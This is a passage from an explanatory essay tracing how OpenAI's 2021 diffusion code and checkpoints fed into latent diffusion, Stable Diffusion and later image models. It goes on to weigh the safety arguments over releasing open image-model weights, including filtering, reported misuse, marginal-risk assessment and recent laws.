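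The group solved this by compressing the image first. An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. The group trained the autoencoder once, partly with a GAN-style network that penalises unrealistic reconstructions, and then froze it. The diffusion model learns to remove noise from latents. To make a picture, it denoises a random latent over many steps, and the decoder runs once at the end. A 256-pixel-square colour image contains 196,608 numbers. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 4 and keeps three channels, the latent has 12,288, a sixteenth as many.

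Too much compression loses detail that the decoder cannot restore. Rombach and colleagues tested compression factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, with the same computing budget for each. Factors of 4 to 16 worked best. After two million training steps, the factor-8 version had an FID 38 points lower than the pixel version. The gap was that large because a pixel model learns little on a small budget. A fully trained ADM did far better than the pixel version in this test.

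Their comparison with the full ADM models on 256-pixel ImageNet is more informative:

| Model | FID | Parameters | Training (V100-days) | Images per second on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, no guidance | 10.94 | 554 million | 916 | 0.12 |
| Latent diffusion, no guidance | 10.56 | 400 million | 271 | 0.7 |
| ADM, classifier guidance | 4.59 | 608 million | 962 | 0.07 |
| Latent diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 3.60 | 400 million | 271 | 0.4 |

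Without guidance, the two models have nearly the same FID, so compression mainly saved computing time. Much of the guided model's lead probably comes from the different guidance method. Training the autoencoder took another 29 V100-days, for a total of 300, a little under a third of ADM's 962. These figures are also converted, because the group trained on newer A100 cards and assumed that each was as fast as 2.2 V100s.

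Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion model took only slightly less training than ADM's less compute-intensive version, which combined guidance with an upsampler and took 349 V100-days. They list that version's FID as 3.85, but that is Dhariwal and Nichol's score for 512-pixel images; the 256-pixel score was 3.94. On LSUN bedrooms, ADM had the better FID, 1.90 against 2.95 for latent diffusion, though it took about four times as much training.

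The group also trained a text-to-image model with 1.45 billion parameters. It reached an FID of 12.63 on a standard set of captioned photographs, close to GLIDE's 12.24, with less than a third of GLIDE's parameters. Without classifier-free guidance, its FID was 23.31.

### What Stable Diffusion inherited

Stable Diffusion is a later text-to-image model built on the same code. Early on, its developers Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues wrote in *Latent Diffusion Models*, the notes to an online demo, that their code "builds heavily on OpenAI's ADM codebase" and on a PyTorch version of diffusion by the programmer Phil Wang, known as lucidrains. Two files contain most of what they took.

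The first, *ddpm.py*, handles training and the arithmetic of adding and removing noise. In a comment at the top of the file, the developers call it a "wild mixture" of lucidrains' code, CompVis's own code for VQGAN, and a file from improved-diffusion, OpenAI's February 2021 repository.

The second file, Rombach's *openaimodel.py* (2022), defines the U-Net. Despite the file's name, no comment in it mentions guided-diffusion, so its exact origin has to be inferred, but the evidence that it came from guided-diffusion is strong. The developers of SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, say they adapted their own U-Net file from guided-diffusion, and SpeechBrain's documentation lists components with the same names and descriptions as those in *openaimodel.py*. One of them, EncoderUNetModel, is the half-network that Dhariwal and Nichol used for their classifiers. Stable Diffusion doesn't need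 it for classifier-free guidance, so it looks like a leftover from copying.

Rombach and colleagues write that they modified the "ablated UNet" by replacing its self-attention layers with small transformers. The corresponding options in *openaimodel.py* have the comment "custom transformer support".

They adopted only part of ADM. The file includes BigGAN's resizing blocks and adaptive group normalization, which had improved ADM's scores, but both are off by default. According to its comments, *ddpm.py* uses fixed variances, so it lacks the learned variances that had let OpenAI's models sample in fewer steps.

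### What was new in Stable Diffusion

The small transformers let the caption influence the picture through cross-attention. A text encoder turns each piece of the caption into a vector. Each position in the image produces a query Q, and each piece of text produces a key K and a value V. The layer then computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1, so each position receives a mixture of the text values that suit it best. A position where a lighthouse is forming can draw mostly on the word "lighthouse".

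According to the model card in Rombach's *stable diffusion*, the first version of Stable Diffusion uses the text half of an OpenAI CLIP model as its text encoder, with the weights frozen. Stable Diffusion therefore contains OpenAI weights, but they come from CLIP rather than guided-diffusion. Disco Diffusion used CLIP to score the unfinished picture at every step, whereas Stable Diffusion uses it only to encode the prompt.

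The developers trained new diffusion weights on subsets of LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images from the internet, first at 256 pixels and then at 512. In the last stage they dropped 10 per cent of the captions to improve classifier-free guidance. The autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, so a 512-pixel image becomes a latent with one forty-eighth as many numbers.

Even with that saving, training took 150,000 hours on A100 cards, according to the model card. That is about 13,750 V100-days at the group's own conversion rate, or 14 times what ADM's guided 256-pixel model took. Compression reduced the compute needed for each step, and the developers used that saving to train on far more data.

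### Diffusion transformers and Open-Sora

In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) then replaced ADM's U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their diffusion transformer, or DiT, cuts the latent into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. For a 256-pixel image, the latent is 32 by 32, and squares of 2 by 2 give a sequence of 256 squares. The largest version reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet, better than both ADM and latent diffusion.

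Most of the rest of DiT's method came from OpenAI. Peebles and Xie state that they kept nearly all of ADM's training settings, as well as its linear noise schedule, its learned variances, its way of encoding the step and class, and its evaluation code. DiT replaced the network that Stable Diffusion had kept, but brought back a technique that Stable Diffusion had dropped.

Peebles and Xie also used a version of ADM's adaptive normalization. They tested four ways of giving the transformer the timestep and class label, and this one worked best. It produced better results than the cross-attention used in latent diffusion, with less computation. They credit earlier GANs as well as ADM for the idea.

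The code spread to video through hpcaitech's *Open-Sora*, an unofficial attempt to reproduce OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Open-Sora's diffusion files have the header "Modified from OpenAI's diffusion repos", followed by links to GLIDE, guided-diffusion and improved-diffusion. They use learned variances by default and include the function for classifier guidance. Open-Sora's first version was a copy of the DiT repository, so DiT's diffusion files almost certainly came from the same three places.

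### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Recent open models have moved further from guided-diffusion. Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, both released in 2025, are transformers trained with flow matching. This method usually mixes image and noise along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1. The network predicts the direction of that line, ε − x₀, and the sampler follows it backwards from noise to image.

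OpenAI's diffusion code is of little use for these two models. Their sampler usually adds no noise between steps, so there is no variance to learn, and a straight path between noise and data replaces the noise schedule. The U-Net file isn't needed either, because both models use transformers. Both still work on latents, but that compression comes from latent diffusion, which OpenAI's release contributed to but did not introduce.

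Current models mostly keep the 2021 approach to sampling. Classifier-free guidance works the same way with flow matching, except that it uses predicted directions instead of predicted noise, and users still set a guidance scale to trade variety for fidelity. Many transformers still use adaptive normalization to give the network the current step. These links, inferred from the methods, show a line of ideas from ADM to current models, but they don't show that any current model contains OpenAI's code.

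### What would have happened without the release

Developers had other code to start from in 2021. Ho and colleagues had published code for Google's TensorFlow in 2020. OpenAI's code "started out as a PyTorch port" of that work, according to the header in Hugging Face's *gaussian diffusion*, a later project's copy of the OpenAI file. Yang Song and colleagues had also released code for closely related models, including a PyTorch version.

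Lucidrains' version was probably the nearest substitute. It was also written in PyTorch, which CompVis used, and had the same permissive MIT licence. Its repository dates from August 2020, six months before improved-diffusion, according to Ecosyste.ms' *denoising-diffusion-pytorch*. Like OpenAI's code, it was based on Ho and colleagues' original, according to Hugging Face's *The Annotated Diffusion Model*. CompVis already used parts of Lucidrains' code in *ddpm.py* and had its own autoencoder from VQGAN, so it had working versions of both the diffusion model and the autoencoder needed for latent diffusion without OpenAI's code.

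OpenAI's code added a large U-Net with settings that Dhariwal and Nichol had already tested at great expense. However, their papers explained much of what they had learned, and the code was not long. According to a teaching module from Purdue University, improved-diffusion has roughly 3,900 lines, and the module reproduces its core in about 750. At least one programmer on GitHub set out to rebuild the February paper's improvements independently. An experienced group could probably have done the same in weeks or a few months, although finding subtle errors in a diffusion model can take longer than writing it.

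Latent diffusion would therefore probably have appeared without the code release, perhaps somewhat later. It is harder to say what would have happened without the papers. Ho and Salimans developed classifier-free guidance in direct response to classifier guidance, and both latent diffusion and DiT used ADM as their main baseline. Shared evaluation code also made those comparisons more reliable. Rombach and colleagues scored one of their ImageNet models with OpenAI's script and with another package, and got FIDs of 7.77 and 7.76. On LSUN bedrooms the gap was wider, at 3.0 and 2.95.

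Hobbyists could have rewritten the 3,900 lines of code, but they could not have paid for the 916 V100-days of training that produced the weights. Without the July checkpoints, CLIP-guided diffusion would have been delayed until another group released a model of similar quality, and hobbyists would probably have kept using VQGAN until then.

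## Misuse and the argument over releasing image models

In the model card for the July 2021 checkpoints, OpenAI (2021) wrote that the models were intended only for research, not for commercial deployment, propaganda or offensive imagery. The code's MIT licence has no such limits, and the update that added the download links included the card but no separate licence for the weights, so OpenAI's conditions were only a request. Replicate charges visitors to run CLIP-guided diffusion, which is at least close to the commercial deployment OpenAI had hoped to avoid.

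### OpenAI's tests before the release

OpenAI had tested whether the models would make it easier to create targeted imagery, which it considered potentially harmful. In one test, staff spent roughly $100 on computing to adapt the ImageNet models to a single LSUN subject. They tried ordinary fine-tuning and trained a classifier to steer generation towards the subject. Both methods gave much worse FIDs than GANs that were already publicly available, so OpenAI concluded that fine-tuning its models did not make image generation significantly cheaper.

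The small budget probably explains part of that result. Renting a V100 in the cloud typically cost about $3 an hour in 2021, so $100 paid for less than a day and a half of training, while the cat model alone had taken 92 V100-days. FID also measures variety, so it was a stricter test than most hobbyists needed to pass. KaliYuga and Shipley wanted a recognisable style and got one from far smaller collections.

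In the other test, OpenAI steered the diffusion models with the public CLIP model. Staff tried giving CLIP the noisy image directly, and also tried giving it the network's estimate of the finished image and working backwards through the whole process. They found it difficult to recover information from CLIP either way, and judged that the diffusion models were unlikely to make this much easier than existing GANs did.

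Steering by the estimated picture is the core of the method Crowson had working six days later. Crowson's notebooks added random patches and penalties, and Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues later acknowledged in *GLIDE* that CLIP guidance typically needs such additions to produce recognisable pictures. OpenAI had tried nearly the right method but underestimated how much some extra engineering could improve the results.

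The claim about GANs is harder to fault. VQGAN could already turn any sentence into a picture with CLIP's help, so the checkpoints improved an existing ability. Many hobbyists switched to diffusion, which suggests that the improvement was real but doesn't show how large it was. OpenAI was probably right about the main worry, fake pictures of particular people, because its checkpoints drew faces badly. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that even the most accessible tools before 2022, such as VQGAN with CLIP, took considerable expertise and left visible flaws that marked the pictures as synthetic.

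### GLIDE (filtered)

OpenAI was more cautious in December 2021. Nichol and Dhariwal, with six co-authors, wrote in *GLIDE* that releasing their new model without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing disinformation or deepfakes. OpenAI withheld the 3.5-billion-parameter model and released one with 300 million parameters, called GLIDE (filtered). It removed images of people from the smaller model's training data, along with many violent images and hate symbols.

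Staff labelled several thousand images by hand to build the filter for people. A program then took three crops of each image, averaged CLIP's features for them and passed the result to a simple classifier. OpenAI set the classifier to miss fewer than 1 per cent of the images with people. Staff checked it on 1,024 further images and found no people among those it let through. They made similar classifiers for violent objects and for two hate symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag. Filtering reduced several hundred million captioned images to about 67 million.

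The check on 1,024 images could have missed many errors in the full dataset. When a sample of n images contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For n = 1,024, that is 0.3 per cent, or roughly 200,000 of the 67 million images. Tests on the finished model are more reassuring, because OpenAI's testers could not get it to draw a recognisable person with any of their prompts.

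According to the model card in the *GLIDE* repository, the filtering also limited the model's knowledge of anything involving people. OpenAI again used the MIT licence and described the release as a research tool, but this time it said only that it did not currently recommend commercial use.

People can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, as well as prompt it. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower filter that removes only children from the training data, using a harmless subject in place of abuse imagery. The best automated detector they tested found 94 per cent of the images of children. They also showed that fine-tuning can restore a subject even after perfect filtering, and concluded that such filters give open-weight models no protection. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues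 tested GLIDE (filtered) with prompts and in combination with other models, but did not report trying to train it to generate people again.

### The combination test

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues tested whether GLIDE (filtered) could become more dangerous when combined with another model. They used it in place of the usual diffusion model in Crowson's CLIP-guided diffusion program. Guided by the public CLIP model, which had been trained on unfiltered data, GLIDE (filtered) produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery.

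They then ran the same program with OpenAI's public ImageNet checkpoint and got pictures of roughly the same quality. For prompts such as "a happy person", the older checkpoint often gave the more recognisable result. OpenAI also wanted to release a CLIP model trained on noisy images, so the group used it to guide both GLIDE (filtered) and a public 64-pixel ImageNet model. The resulting violent images and images of people were not significantly better than those made with existing public CLIP models. The published evidence for these comparisons consists of sample pictures and the testers' impressions, without scores.

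The July release had become the baseline for judging the December one. An obvious objection is that this baseline rises with every release. Suppose a company accepts any model that makes convincing fakes at most 10 per cent easier to produce than the best public model does. Ten releases in a row could pass and together make fakes about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as easy to produce. No single decision would look reckless, and the company would have set most of the baselines itself.

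The reply is that nobody can withdraw the ImageNet checkpoint, which was released earlier. In December 2021 a person who wanted hateful pictures could already use it, so withholding GLIDE (filtered) would have deprived researchers of a model and hindered that person very little. Both points are sound. Comparing a model with current tools shows what one more release would change, but a company judging its whole policy needs a fixed starting point, such as the tools of early 2021.

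The new model barely changed the baseline because it was no better than the old one at the things OpenAI feared. The large jump came eight months later, with a model from other developers that was far better than both.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI did not release the weights of DALL-E 2, which it announced in April 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* lists Dhariwal and Nichol among the model's five researchers. A limited number of trusted users tried the model first, and by May the company was adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). A wider beta followed in July. Users sent prompts to OpenAI's servers, where the company could block requests, monitor accounts and change its filters.

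OpenAI could not reuse GLIDE's strictest filter for DALL-E 2, which had to draw people. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI instead removed violent and sexual images, using classifiers built the same way. The filters discarded about 5 per cent of the data, but they also made captions with the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent, against 6 per cent for "man". A model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI corrected most of the imbalance by giving extra weight in training to images resembling those the filters had removed.

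OpenAI preferred to filter out too much training data rather than too little, because it could always teach the model new things later, whereas making a model forget is much harder. That reasoning works for a company that keeps its weights private, but once the weights are public, anyone can train the model on what was filtered out.

Stable Diffusion came out in two stages in August 2022. In the first, described in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, researchers could apply for the weights. The terms in Rombach and Patrick Esser's *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* (2022) limited the weights to research and forbade sharing them, but someone leaked them within days. Rombach and Esser also warned in the card that the training data contained adult material and was not fit for use in products without further safety mechanisms.

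The public release followed on 22 August (Willison, 2022). The new licence, Creative ML OpenRAIL-M, allows commercial use but forbids certain purposes, including breaking the law and generating false information. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI placed responsibility for ethical and legal use on the user. The company also announced a safety classifier that removes some images by default, and said users could readily adjust it. Kamachee and colleagues note that anyone who downloaded the system could also switch the classifier off.

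### Reported harms

Within months, people were using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The early targets were mostly celebrities, but new fine-tuning tools later made it possible to target someone with only a few photographs, which put anyone with pictures online at risk. Kamachee and colleagues attribute most of this abuse to a small number of open-weight models, chiefly Stable Diffusion and the later Flux models. They know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 this way at scale.

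The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These include cases that don't involve images, such as AI-written grooming guides. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, reported in January 2026 that it had discovered 26,362 per cent more photorealistic AI abuse videos in 2025 than in 2024. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) gives the foundation's figure as 26,385 per cent. Either figure means the foundation found about 265 videos in 2025 for each one in 2024, so the 2024 count must have been small. Mai and colleagues also cite an estimate that websites for "nudifying" photographs of real people receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month.

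Such counts reflect both greater use and better detection and reporting, and they rarely record which model made an image. None covers OpenAI's 2021 checkpoints separately, so the counts cannot show whether anyone misused them. The models that researchers name all came later and have their own weights. Of these, Stable Diffusion is the most closely linked to OpenAI's release, through code that its developers could have replaced.

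Openness alone does not explain which models people misuse. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a site for sharing models, and an archive of it for variants of ten open video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 41 per cent of the results for ordinary variants and 62 per cent of those for sexual ones. For Mochi 1, the shares were 14 and 0.7 per cent. The search counted all sexual content, consensual or not, and did not establish why the two models differ.

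### The case for restriction

Soon after Stable Diffusion's release, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that OpenAI and Stability AI shared responsibility for the harm (*OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*). They credited OpenAI with effective safeguards on DALL-E 2. But OpenAI had also proved that such a model was possible and published many of the details, and an open equivalent appeared less than five months later. They argued that a company assessing a new model should consider the copies it will inspire. They conceded that abusive generators were probably inevitable, but said a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers more time.

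Calling Stable Diffusion a "copycat" overstates DALL-E 2's influence on it. Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. They had built it partly on OpenAI's earlier code. DALL-E 2 may have inspired Stability AI to fund a large model, but any contribution OpenAI made to the technology came mainly through work it had released publicly, including its 2021 diffusion code and a CLIP text encoder.

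Readers who replied to Casper and colleagues compared image models to film and cameras, which people also use for propaganda and sex crimes. Society punishes those uses and keeps the technology. One reader objected that the post contained no estimate of how many people the models would hurt. The later figures are a partial answer, but they do not settle whether the harm outweighs the benefits.

The main practical difference between open and closed models is control after release. OpenAI could quickly ban a DALL-E 2 user or fix a filter. Mai and colleagues explain that developers who release open weights have only indirect signs of how their models are used, such as download counts and the pictures people share. Some developers put hidden watermarks in their models' output, but researchers disagree on whether these survive fine-tuning. According to *Position* (2026), offenders can also fine-tune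 an open model to remove its safeguards, and hosting sites and search engines make the altered versions easy to find.

### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An assessor first identifies a specific threat and works out the existing risk and defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier studies of open-model misuse had left at least one step incomplete.

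They concluded that open models added considerable risk for sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such fakes with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models made the fakes much easier to produce without skills, and they could learn a specific person's appearance. Good defences also seemed hard to find, because many of the models run on a laptop or a phone.

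By the same reasoning, though, the July 2021 checkpoints probably added very little risk of this kind of abuse. A person who wanted such an image already had purpose-built tools, and OpenAI's ImageNet models were worse at faces and bodies than at dogs.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that marginal risk alone cannot settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the harms of withholding the model. They also allow for comparisons with hypothetical alternatives, such as offering the same model as a closed service. Such a comparison is a stricter test for Stable Diffusion than a comparison with Photoshop, since DALL-E 2 offered ordinary users much of the same benefit with far less abuse.

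### What researchers did with the weights

Kapoor and colleagues list innovation, outside scrutiny and reproducible experiments among the benefits of releasing model weights. Open weights also give more people a say in what a model should be allowed to draw. OpenAI's unconditional ImageNet checkpoint also helped safety researchers working on protecting classifiers from adversarial attacks.

In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues used the checkpoint in DiffPure, a defence that cleans an image before a classifier receives it. It adds enough random noise to obscure an attacker's changes but not the image's main content. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, largely, the attacker's changes with it.

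Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the same checkpoint that year to obtain a mathematical guarantee. Their method adds noise of strength σ to an image many times, cleans each copy with a single pass through the diffusion network and has an ordinary classifier vote on the results. If the winning label has a probability p of receiving each vote, no attack smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here r is the Euclidean length of the change to the image, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is 0.64. On ImageNet, the method gave the correct label with a guarantee up to r = 0.5 for 71 per cent of test images, 14 percentage points more than the previous best. Carlini and colleagues trained nothing new for this.

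Neither project could have relied on a service that returned only finished pictures, because both needed to run the network on their own noisy images. OpenAI could have given the weights only to approved researchers, but when Stability AI tried something similar with Stable Diffusion, a leak ended the restriction within days. Limited access also tends to favour people with institutional ties, and Crowson's circle of volunteers might not have qualified.

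### Release under newer laws

Recent laws mostly target abusive uses and purpose-built tools. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to act on valid removal requests within 48 hours. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans making, possessing or distributing image generators intended for child abuse material. Mai and colleagues explain that this offence depends on the maker's intent and doesn't cover a model just because it can produce such material. The ban would therefore be unlikely to apply to a general research release like guided-diffusion.

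The same Act lets the government authorise organisations to test whether models can produce abuse imagery. Without that authorisation, the testing could itself be a crime. The scheme was not yet operating in November 2026. The United States has no equivalent, so developers there have no specific legal protection when they test an image model for this risk before releasing it.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that existing law may unintentionally criminalise sharing open-weight models, and that researchers are responsible for what they release even if others modify it later. Its recommendations for photorealistic models include stricter cleaning of training data, staged releases with testing at each stage, and archives that can remove a model if necessary. OpenAI did some testing in July 2021 but released all 15 files at once, and copies have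 since spread to sites it does not control.
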